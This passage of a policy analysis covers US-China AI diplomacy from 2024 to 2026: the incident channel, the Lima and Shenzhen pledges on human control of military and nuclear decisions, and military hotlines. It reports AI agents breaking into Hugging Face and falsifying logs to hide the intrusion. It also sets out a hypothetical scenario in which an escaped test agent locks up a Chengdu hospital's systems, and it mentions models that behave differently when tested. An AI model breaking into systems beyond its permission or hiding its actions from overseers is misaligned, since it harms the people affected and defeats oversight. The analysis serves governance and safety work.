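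Both resolutions apply only to AI "in the non-military domain". Neither is binding, so co-sponsoring them committed the two governments to very little. By supporting each other's resolutions, the governments showed that they could cooperate on AI while their relations were poor. Their support does not show what they would accept on weapons, because the drafters excluded that subject and no government had to take a position on it.

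### The 2026 dialogue, from May to September

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent was the first to announce it, telling CNBC on 14 May, exactly two years after the Geneva meeting, that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking. He said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In the remarks TAG24 quoted, Guo talked about developing and governing AI for the good of humanity and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

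Bessent's concern stemmed from a recent decision by the US company Anthropic to withhold a model called Mythos from public release because hackers might exploit it, as TAG24 explained. Keeping such models from criminals and terrorists is a convenient goal for two rivals because it doesn't limit how their own governments or armed forces use them.

Little became public over the summer. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 7 September about reports that AI talks would take place within weeks, spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication, according to Xinhua. The US and China discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during economic and trade consultations between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Chinese announcement, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*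 (2026), contained one sentence on AI, at the end, with no details.

Bessent was more forthcoming. He called the meeting a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and described plans for a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents escaping their operators' control. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task online by itself, for instance by searching websites, writing code and logging in to other systems.

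On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the New York exchange the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This wording is compatible with the earlier Geneva talks, which foreign ministry officials had run. It also shows that between 2024 and 2026 China moved responsibility for AI talks from diplomats to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

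The September summit in Washington then made the arrangement official. In both governments' texts, the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in the wording of the White House fact sheet (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This purpose does not oblige either government to decide anything.

Officials' explanations afterwards were much further apart. Guo said on 28 September that China wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its centre and was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels, according to Xinhua. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. A proposal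 that includes a UN role would therefore probably fail in Washington whatever else it contained. A drafter who wants agreement on, say, testing would do better to leave the word "governance" out of the shared text and let Beijing use it at home.

### Bessent's speech and the round due in November

Bessent set out the American aims most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group, in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

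The phrase about human judgement covers AI in general, and Bessent didn't mention armed forces in the passages reporters quoted. Still, the phrase was the closest the published plans for the dialogue had come to military AI. Ten days later, he reported the Shenzhen pledge on human involvement in military decisions. It isn't publicly known whether his officials had planned the pledge in the dialogue or the presidents arrived at it themselves.

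At the Washington summit, the two governments had set the next exchange for November, but published evidence doesn't confirm that it took place. UDN reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams were working online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. No other outlet is known to have reported that date. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next dialogue as due that month, so Caixin doesn't seem to have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised round.

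By 4 December, no account of a November round had appeared from either government or in the press. Officials could have met privately, but China's commerce ministry had been quick to publicise other meetings from the same set of talks. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and UDN soon reported the ministry's notice about it. A completed AI round would have been at least as newsworthy.

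The round may simply be late. In UDN's account of the New York exchange, the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, and Trump and Xi were due to see each other again in Miami in December. The commerce ministry's announcements are the first source to check for whether the round took place. In October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and at what level, and Mao referred the question to the "competent" department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

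### How the AI incident channel would have to work

The channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks, even without a published procedure. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is a bit misleading, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline so that leaders could discuss events they already knew about. The first people to know about an AI incident would probably be engineers at a company or technicians at an organisation the AI had broken into.

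Information therefore has to pass through several people and offices before one government can warn the other. Someone detects the incident and reports it to their own government. If officials there decide it is serious enough to pass on, a particular office sends the message. An office in the other country receives it and gets it to people who can act. The two sides then exchange whatever they need to stop the damage.

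Most of the available detail on these steps comes from three experts VOA interviewed. Paul Triolo advises companies on China and technology at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson work at the Brookings Institution. None of them spoke for a government. The table separates their suggestions from what officials have made public.

| Step | Made public by the governments | Suggested by experts |
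|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | Triolo: look for AI agents that get into websites or other online resources without permission |
| Domestic reporting | Nothing specific to the channel | Triolo: both governments must first require large AI companies to report serious incidents |
| Threshold | Only that incidents should be "serious", in Bessent's speech | Chan: serious physical or economic harm. Sisson: accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks with AI are two different categories |
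| Sender | Either government can warn the other; no office named | Triolo: dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators |
| Recipient | No office named | Sisson: the leaders, and quickly, if the incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems |
| Response | Nothing | Chan: begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public |

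At a Brookings event in October, Chan made the suggestion in the table's last row and called it "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). On the threshold row, Stan reported that the United States had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published descriptions of the agreement don't contain that limit. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

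People had real incidents in mind. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, according to VOA. Neither case involved China. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if one had, it's unclear how either government would have assured the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

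### An example: an American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. It is 8 p.m. in California and 11 a.m. the next day in Chengdu. Because of a mistake in the test set-up, the agent can reach the real internet. It finds a Chengdu hospital with a weak password on its remote-access server, logs in and starts changing settings. By 11:40 doctors can't open patient records, and the hospital is sending ambulances elsewhere.

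The hospital detects the problem first, but its technicians can see only that the traffic comes from an American cloud provider. They can't tell whether the source is an escaped test, a criminal gang or a US military unit. The company could explain that it was a test, but it may not know yet that the test has escaped, especially if the agent has altered the logs.

The two halves are then reported at very different speeds. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour. The American company's duties are weaker. California's law on advanced AI models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the law's definitions, an agent that escaped control and locked up a records system might not count as a critical safety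 incident unless somebody was hurt. So Beijing could know about an attack from American soil within hours, while nobody in the US federal government had heard of it. Triolo puts domestic reporting first because a direct line doesn't help a government that has no information to send over it.

If an engineer notices at 12:30 Chengdu time and the company calls Washington immediately, officials then have to decide whether the incident crosses the threshold. It did so at 11:00, when the agent logged in, if the trigger is unauthorised access, which Triolo considers likely, or at 11:40 if officials wait for serious harm, as Chan expects. Using unauthorised access would produce many messages about break-ins that came to nothing, each of which would embarrass a company. Waiting for serious harm would spare both governments those messages, but the warning would arrive when the other side was already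 looking for someone to blame.

Beijing could also use the line to ask whether an American company was running the agent. In this example, it could have asked an hour before Washington knew there was anything to report. Officials have described the channel only as a way for each side to alert the other. Giving each side the right to ask questions, with a time limit for a first answer, would be a small addition and might be the most useful part of the channel.

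The message next needs a recipient who is on duty at any hour and knows how to act on it. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance ministry is an unusual place for an overnight technical duty officer. In China, the warning would have to reach the internet regulator and the police, who can help the hospital. It should also go to the PLA's cyber forces, who may otherwise be preparing to retaliate against the wrong target.

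The last step is the response, where the American side has a credibility problem because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. Washington can offer better evidence than an apology by having the company shut down the agent and by handing over the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, with a list of the settings it changed. An attacker could supply all this too, but would lose its access to the network by doing so. The drawback for an honest government is that these details reveal something about how the company tests its models. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

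The reverse case is harder because many leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If a person in a third country used one to break into a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese developer would have no logs, and Beijing might know less about the attack than the hospital did. An "AI agent from China" could be one that a Chinese company built, one that runs on servers in China, or one that a Chinese citizen operates elsewhere. The simplest rule would probably give the duty to warn to the country where the agent is running, because its authorities can switch off the servers.

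The channel would be much less useful for the deliberate attacks in Sisson's second category. No government would use it to disclose its own espionage, so at most one side could ask about an attack and the other deny it. The channel matters for military AI because it could keep an accident with civilian software from being mistaken for the start of a military campaign. If a PLA drone fired by mistake, the two armed forces would still have to resolve the incident between themselves.

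### Which officials should lead

The Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon are the obvious candidates to lead the talks on the American side, and each would bring a different Chinese counterpart. The Treasury leads them now. Bessent can get a decision from Trump, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, so the talks have more political weight than Yang and Chhabra could provide in 2024. AI also benefits from being on the agenda of officials who already meet for trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round by September 2026. Chan made a similar point about authority at the Brookings event reported by China Daily, saying that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that the leadership wants them to take part.

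The drawback is that the officials responsible for AI must also spend time on tariffs and soybeans, and on the disputes over them. The lead agency on each side is also one of those that impose or protest against restrictions. UDN reported that on 1 December China's commerce ministry complained about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

Diplomats would know more about arms control and about drafting texts that keep their meaning in translation. Talks led by foreign ministries have been tried only once, in Geneva, and went badly, though one meeting in an election year is weak evidence. Only defence officials could say what a human operator does in a given command system, or promise to change it. But their involvement would make the talks fragile, since China has repeatedly cut military contacts to protest against US actions over Taiwan.

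It seems best to leave Bessent and He in charge and add a small group of defence officials under them. The group would get its instructions from people close to both presidents and could skip a meeting during a Taiwan dispute without halting the whole dialogue. The PLA might send someone who is only allowed to listen, but even that would be an improvement on the Geneva talks, which had no PLA representative as far as the published participant lists show.

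### A broad or a narrow agenda

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in comments carried by TAG24, that he expected the 2026 talks to be broader than those of 2024. He suggested that the two countries might exchange views on subjects such as AI's effect on youth employment. Such subjects are easy to discuss because neither side has a secret to protect. They can keep a dialogue going when relations are bad, but they can also fill a two-day meeting and leave no time for the difficult items.

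Most of the American experts want less from the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

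Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed a more technical exchange, according to China Daily. Specialists would compare how they test for loss of control, how they build sealed test environments that reliably contain a model, and how they examine models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither government would have to accept a limit in return. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in Caixin, arguing that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal fits Bessent's interest in testing before release. It would also help the incident channel, because a company that has tested a model properly is more likely to recognise its behaviour in someone else's network.

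Armed forces have the same technical problems. A navy also needs to know whether software will behave in combat as it did in trials, and it could use a method for detecting when a model recognises a test. Testing may therefore be the easiest way to bring military AI into the existing dialogue, as long as the first exchanges cover methods and not particular weapons. One objection is that better testing also makes better weapons, which officials in both capitals would notice. They could limit the exchange to methods that researchers have already published.

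It would probably be a mistake to call any of this arms control yet. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

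The next round could be limited to the incident channel, testing methods and one question about military use. That question might be what each government means by human involvement in a decision, since Bessent says the presidents have already agreed that a human should be involved.

### Export controls inside or outside the room

Sun suggested that the two governments discuss exports of advanced US chips in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. The Biden administration tried to keep the subject out of the 2024 talks by declaring its restrictions non-negotiable, but the Chinese delegation raised them anyway. Keeping the two subjects separate is even harder in 2026, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations and the same people lead both.

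Disputes over technology exports in November did not help the talks. Two days after Bessent's speech, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese commerce ministry protested against such limits in its statement of 1 December.

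Putting chip export controls on the AI agenda would give Beijing a reason to value the dialogue, and it might offer more on safety in exchange. But US officials would then have to defend the idea of trading chips for promises that nobody could check, and even the appearance of a bargain could weaken support for the dialogue in Congress. Keeping chips off the agenda has a drawback too, since Chinese officials would find it hard to discuss the benefits of AI for two days without mentioning the hardware they aren't allowed to buy.

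A workable compromise is to let each side open by stating its position on export controls, for an agreed time and without a reply, and to leave any bargaining for the trade session. The delegations should also agree in advance that neither will withhold an incident warning because of a new chip rule. Otherwise, a new rule from the Commerce Department could hold up a warning from Washington that the hospital in Chengdu needs.

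## Wording a leaders' pledge on human control: Lima in 2024 and Shenzhen in 2026

The civilian talks haven't produced any commitment about armed forces. The only two pledges on military AI came from the presidents, and both are short.

### The American and Chinese accounts of Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 for about 90 minutes, and each government then published its own readout. The table sets the White House text beside two Chinese ones, the Chinese-language account by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang and the English version in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce.

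| Subject | White House | China, in Chinese | China, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定" | The presidents "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Military AI in general | The leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Nothing |
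| Other AI | Address risks, improve safety and international cooperation, promote AI for the good of all | Strengthen international cooperation, promote AI for good and for all | The same as in Chinese |

The two English versions of the nuclear sentence differ only in the verb. The meeting was held through interpreters and also covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Korea, so the two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same thirteen words by chance. Officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand, which makes the sentence better evidence of a shared position than most lines in parallel readouts.

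The Chinese sentence is less exact because its grammar allows two readings. In one, humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English. In the other, the two sides should stand by their existing decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading is arguably wider, since using a weapon includes choosing where it lands. Beijing's own translation follows the first, so a negotiator can't rely much on the second, but the translators of any joint text should make clear which is meant.

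The sentence on "prudent and responsible" military AI is missing from both Chinese versions. Beijing probably didn't object to the words themselves, since its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked all countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to AI in the military field. Chinese officials haven't explained the omission, but they may have preferred not to connect a leaders' meeting with what the PLA builds. Anyone who cites Lima as a US-China agreement on military AI in general is therefore relying on the American text alone.

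### Why Washington wanted the pledge

Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the agreement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House also presented the pledge as proof that rivals could still cooperate. In a statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), it called the pledge important for "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

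China had never made such a statement, although Washington had been asking for one. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a Chinese and a Russian commitment like the one it had made with Britain and France. China didn't make one. In July it suspended the arms control talks, where the subject would naturally have come up, and in September it declined to endorse the document from the Seoul summit on military AI. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, wrote that the presidents reached their agreement after "months of reported resistance".

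Beijing hasn't said publicly why it held back or why it changed its mind. It has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should move first on nuclear restraint, so it tends to be wary of American requests in this area. The timing may have helped, because Biden had two months left in office and wanted to secure what he had gained with Xi before Trump took over. By agreeing to one sentence, Xi could end his relationship with Biden on good terms and show the next administration that China would still make agreements, without conceding much.

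### Reading the nuclear sentence

Press reports overstated the pledge. For example, according to Free Malaysia Today's headline, the two presidents agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, but the sentence in the readouts covers only the decision to use them.

The nuclear sentence appears in a passage about AI but doesn't mention AI, and its wording would apply just as well to a simple mechanical trigger. It also doesn't specify which human must be in control. Either a president or a submarine captain whom a president had authorized in advance would satisfy it. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government has to change anything.

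The sentence leaves out most of the work of nuclear command and control, as four cases show.

An early-warning program might report with 97% confidence that forty missiles are on their way, and a president with ten minutes to decide might order a launch. Because a human made the decision, that government could say it had kept the pledge, even if a software fault had caused the warning. The Western promise of 2022 would be harder to satisfy because it also covers "informing" the decision.

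A decision-support system that recommends a strike also seems compatible with the pledge. The program might rank three options, advise attacking before the other side's bombers take off, and show the time remaining, but the president could still refuse. Whether this amounts to control depends on whether the president has any other basis for judging the advice, which neither readout requires. An American official could argue that blind approval isn't control, and a Chinese official could reply that nobody had agreed to that definition.

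The pledge is harder to apply to software that selects targets after a human order. A president might order a strike on the other side's mobile missile launchers and let software find them and assign a warhead to each. Under the English wording, the president has decided to use nuclear weapons and the rest is carrying out the order. But if the software sends a warhead to a launcher parked on the edge of a large city, it's doubtful that the president really decided on that use. The wider reading of the Chinese sentence would help here. A drafter could also copy Senator Gillibrand's bill, which names target selection separately from launch.

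Automatic launch is the only one of the four that clearly breaks the pledge. If sensors register nuclear explosions and a computer fires without human input, no human made the decision. Even then, the two governments could argue about when a human has to decide. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI-based system that could order a nuclear response based on choices made in advance. A defender of such a system would say that the president decided when approving those choices.

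The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, would probably comply with the Lima wording. As historians usually describe it, the system could transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but those officers would still have had to decide whether to launch. So a country could automate almost everything before that final decision and still comply with the pledge.

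### Whether Lima was a first step or a free gesture

Nover called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden, and Sullivan described it almost as warmly as a first step. Renshaw and Hunnicutt noted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a declaration before. The best support for Nover and Sullivan's view is the existence of a Chinese text. Chinese diplomats can now repeat it without asking for new permission, and a PLA planner who wants a more automated command system has to reckon with a position that Xi took personally.

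The argument that the pledge required no concessions begins with what American commanders had already said. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre and a strong advocate of the technology, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Less than three weeks before Lima, General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Lima pledge allowed everything he had described.

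In a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Peter Rautenbach made the more basic criticism that keeping humans in the loop isn't enough to make AI safe for nuclear weapons, because AI elsewhere in the command system can shape what those humans believe. His argument predates Lima but applies directly to a sentence that covers the final decision and leaves out early warning.

Sullivan's own account partly supports the critics, because governments find it easy to give up something they don't expect to want for years. But that is also a good time to ask for a ban. Once an armed force has built an automated system, its commanders rely on it and its contractors want to keep it, so a ban becomes much harder to agree on.

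The word "first" is the weaker part of Sullivan's claim, because no second step followed. The pledge was worth getting even though it required little of either government, but it has lost much of its value because neither used it to ask for more.

### Bessent's formulas for Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Mint quoted him. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. In the same sentence, Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

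These are two different pledges. Reuters, carried by The Straits Times, led with the first, reporting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bloomberg, carried by Mint, led with the second, reporting a ban on major military actions by AI alone. Later in the interview, Bessent gave a third version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

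The next table applies the three versions to some examples. The answers are judgements, because Bessent defined none of his terms.

| Example | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | Human involved when a "major military operation" is launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reroutes supply trucks and nobody checks | Breaks the pledge | Allowed | Allowed |
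| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile by itself | Breaks the pledge, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A patrol drone shoots down a crewed aircraft without asking anyone | Breaks the pledge | Unclear: it is one shot, but it could start a war | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an offensive in which drones choose all the targets | Breaks the pledge | Probably breaks it | Allowed |
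| An officer approves 200 targets an hour on a program's advice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Bessent probably didn't mean the first formula literally. Both navies have guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because crews may have only seconds to react. Requiring a human decision each time would force both countries to switch off an important defence, and neither would agree to that in a remark at a summit.

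The second formula is much closer to what the two armed forces already do, so it would change less. Its weak point is the word "major". A commander would normally call a large bombing campaign major and a single shot minor, but a single shot at a crewed aircraft near Taiwan could be the most dangerous thing either side does all year. If the two governments keep the word, they need to decide whether it refers to an action's size or its likely consequences.

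None of the three versions would restrain the officer in the last row, who has about 18 seconds for each target and might be doing little more than pressing a button. The first and third require only that a person be "involved", as the officer is, and the second rules out only "autonomous" software, which this isn't. The presidents' wording in Lima did include the word "control".

### What China and Trump said about Shenzhen

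Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting contains nothing on military AI. According to the Chinese text, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and make sure AI always stays under human control. Xi's line is about AI in general, but Rediff (2026) printed an English version of it beside Bessent's quotation, which makes the two look like accounts of the same agreement.

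Xinhua also presented the line as something Xi said, whereas its account of Lima included the nuclear sentence among the points the two presidents shared. For Shenzhen, Xinhua described an "action plan" for stable relations as shared, among other points, but nothing on AI. In its paragraph on Trump's remarks, it listed super intelligence, farm goods and energy as fields for more cooperation.

Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House on 24 September, when, according to Xinhua, he told Trump that humans should keep control of AI technology. Nobody took that as a military pledge then, so it is hard to treat his November statement as confirmation of one.

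No Chinese official is known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account by early December. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated Xi's words about human control, as ANP reported in *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. But it did so on the Thursday of the meeting, a day before Bessent's interview, so it was not replying to him. The foreign ministry's daily briefings and the defence ministry's monthly press conference are the best places to check for a response.

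Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He told Fox News that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules for AI, and told NBC that they both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. On Friday he told reporters at the White House that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date, and he did not mention armed forces in any of these reported remarks.

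He discussed nuclear weapons as a separate subject on the flight home. In a telephone interview reported by UDN, he said that Xi agreed with the idea of limiting them, but that it was very hard to get a country with 4,000 warheads to give up half.

VOA found that no written statement released after the Trump-Xi talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The governments could have put the pledge in writing, because the leaders adopted another text that same Thursday. Realitatea reported that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a four-point "Peace Declaration" on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform. The declaration did not cover AI.

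The pledge may have come up too late for anyone to draft it. In his New York speech the week before, Bessent said he wanted to use the Shenzhen visit to discuss a channel for reporting risks and common practice for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"事宜* (2026), which mentions no military items. UDN's list of officials at the meeting includes the finance, trade and foreign policy teams from both countries but no defence minister or military officer.

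It seems most likely that the presidents exchanged general remarks about human control and that Bessent made them sound more precise than they were. But Bessent was in the room, and Chinese readouts often leave things out, so Xi may have accepted something close to Bessent's wording. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi were due to meet again, but it had not yet taken place as of 4 December. A matching sentence on military decisions in both countries' readouts would remove most of the doubt. The action plan that Xinhua mentioned could also contain such a sentence, and it would give officials more time to agree on the wording.

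### Five questions for any pledge

A reader can judge a pledge on human control, whether it is a signed treaty or a remark on television, by asking who is bound, which act and which systems it covers, how anyone would check compliance, and what happens if someone breaks it.

| Question | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The two presidents, politically; neither readout mentions successors or armed forces | Trump and Xi, according to one American official |
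| Which act? | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision, autonomy in a major action, or the launch of a major operation |
| Which systems? | None named, so the wording fits any kind of automation | "SI", without a definition |
| How is it checked? | No provision | No provision |
| What follows a breach? | No provision | No provision |

The Lima pledge does better on the first two questions, because both governments published the sentence and it names one act that everybody can recognise. But Biden made the pledge for the United States, and nothing in it obliges a later president to repeat it. Xi is still in power, so the Chinese pledge has had more continuity than the American one.

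The new American term, "superintelligence", makes it unclear which systems a pledge would cover, a problem the Lima wording avoided. In technical writing, the term usually means a machine that surpasses people in every field, and Realitatea pointed out that, by the industry's own assessments, today's best models are still far from that. Under that definition, Bessent's pledge would apply to no weapon in service. He clearly meant AI in general, and China's foreign ministry has been polite about the term. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it. A drafter would still do better to leave out both "AI" and "superintelligence" and describe what the machine does, such as selecting a target or releasing a weapon.

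Neither pledge gives the two governments a way to check on each other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained what "major" means or how anyone would monitor compliance. The usual penalty for breaking such a promise is a public complaint. Xi made one in Lima, warning Biden that the United States would hurt its image and damage trust if it always said one thing and did another. But a government can complain only about a breach it can detect, and if one country secretly gave a computer the authority to launch missiles, the other might not find out until after the launch.

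### What an unchecked promise is worth

Bessent listed the Shenzhen agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. He argued that the agreement was unrelated to competition over AI, since both countries could want a human involved before a major operation. This is a reasonable defence of a promise made without verification, because neither side has much reason to cheat if neither wants a machine to start a war.

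Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, accepted the principle but wanted clear limits on which decisions belong to humans. Without them, he told VOA, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. This could happen gradually even in an armed force that sincerely supports human control, if its officers have a little less time each year to check each recommendation. Liao also said that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

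Past promises between nuclear powers support both of them. In June 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could check that the other had complied, and crews can retarget a missile very quickly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, had already criticised a similar US-Russian pledge from 1994 for this reason. The 1998 promise improved the mood of the summit but probably had little other effect.

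A promise that no one verifies can achieve far more when it requires visible action. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later accused Russia of not completing its promised steps.

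The closest US-China precedent is a 2015 pledge on hacking. That September, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Like the Lima statement, the pledge appeared in each government's own account of a summit, but it named a specific act, and the victims could often detect the thefts. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun a year before the pledge. By late 2018, a senior US official said publicly that China had gone well beyond what it had agreed to. The pledge may have helped for a while, and it gave Washington a standard to cite when the thefts increased again.

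The Lima pledge resembles the 1998 promise more than the other two, because keeping it requires no visible action. Bessent's pledge is weaker still, because the two governments haven't published common wording that either can cite.

A better sentence needn't be much longer. Each president could promise that a named person will authorise every use of nuclear weapons, and that people will check any warning of attack against a second source before a president acts on it. The presidents could also tell defence officials to meet by a fixed date and explain how each side does this. The promise about warnings would still be impossible to verify from outside, but both governments would know if the meeting didn't happen.

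## Using military channels when forces meet or a crisis starts

American and Chinese officers have rules, a telephone link and regular meetings to handle situations that a leaders' pledge on human control doesn't address, such as a foreign warship cutting across a ship's bow. Their defence ministries negotiated most of these arrangements between 1998 and 2015, when nearly every ship and aircraft involved had a crew.

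### What each channel does

When two ships meet, the captains communicate by radio, lights and flags. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers them to the international collision regulations and to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and procedures that 21 Pacific navies had approved earlier that year. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and it is "without prejudice" to the two countries' policies on military activity in exclusive economic zones, which reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, as The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) pointed out. The two governments disagree about whether the United States may gather intelligence in China's zone. The rules therefore cover how close a U.S. surveillance ship may come to a Chinese frigate, but not whether it should be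 there.

The Defense Telephone Link is a secure line between the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry. Patterson reports in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that the two sides agreed on it in February 2008 after years of talks. Under a 2015 annex published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the caller gives 48 hours' notice and sends a written proposal that names both speakers, the reason for the call and two possible times. The other side then has 24 hours to accept or decline in writing.

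In a crisis, the caller can skip the notice, and either side can suggest a substitute if the person requested is unavailable. But the annex still allows 24 hours for a reply, and the whole mechanism is voluntary, so a ministry can take a day to refuse a call without breaking the procedure.

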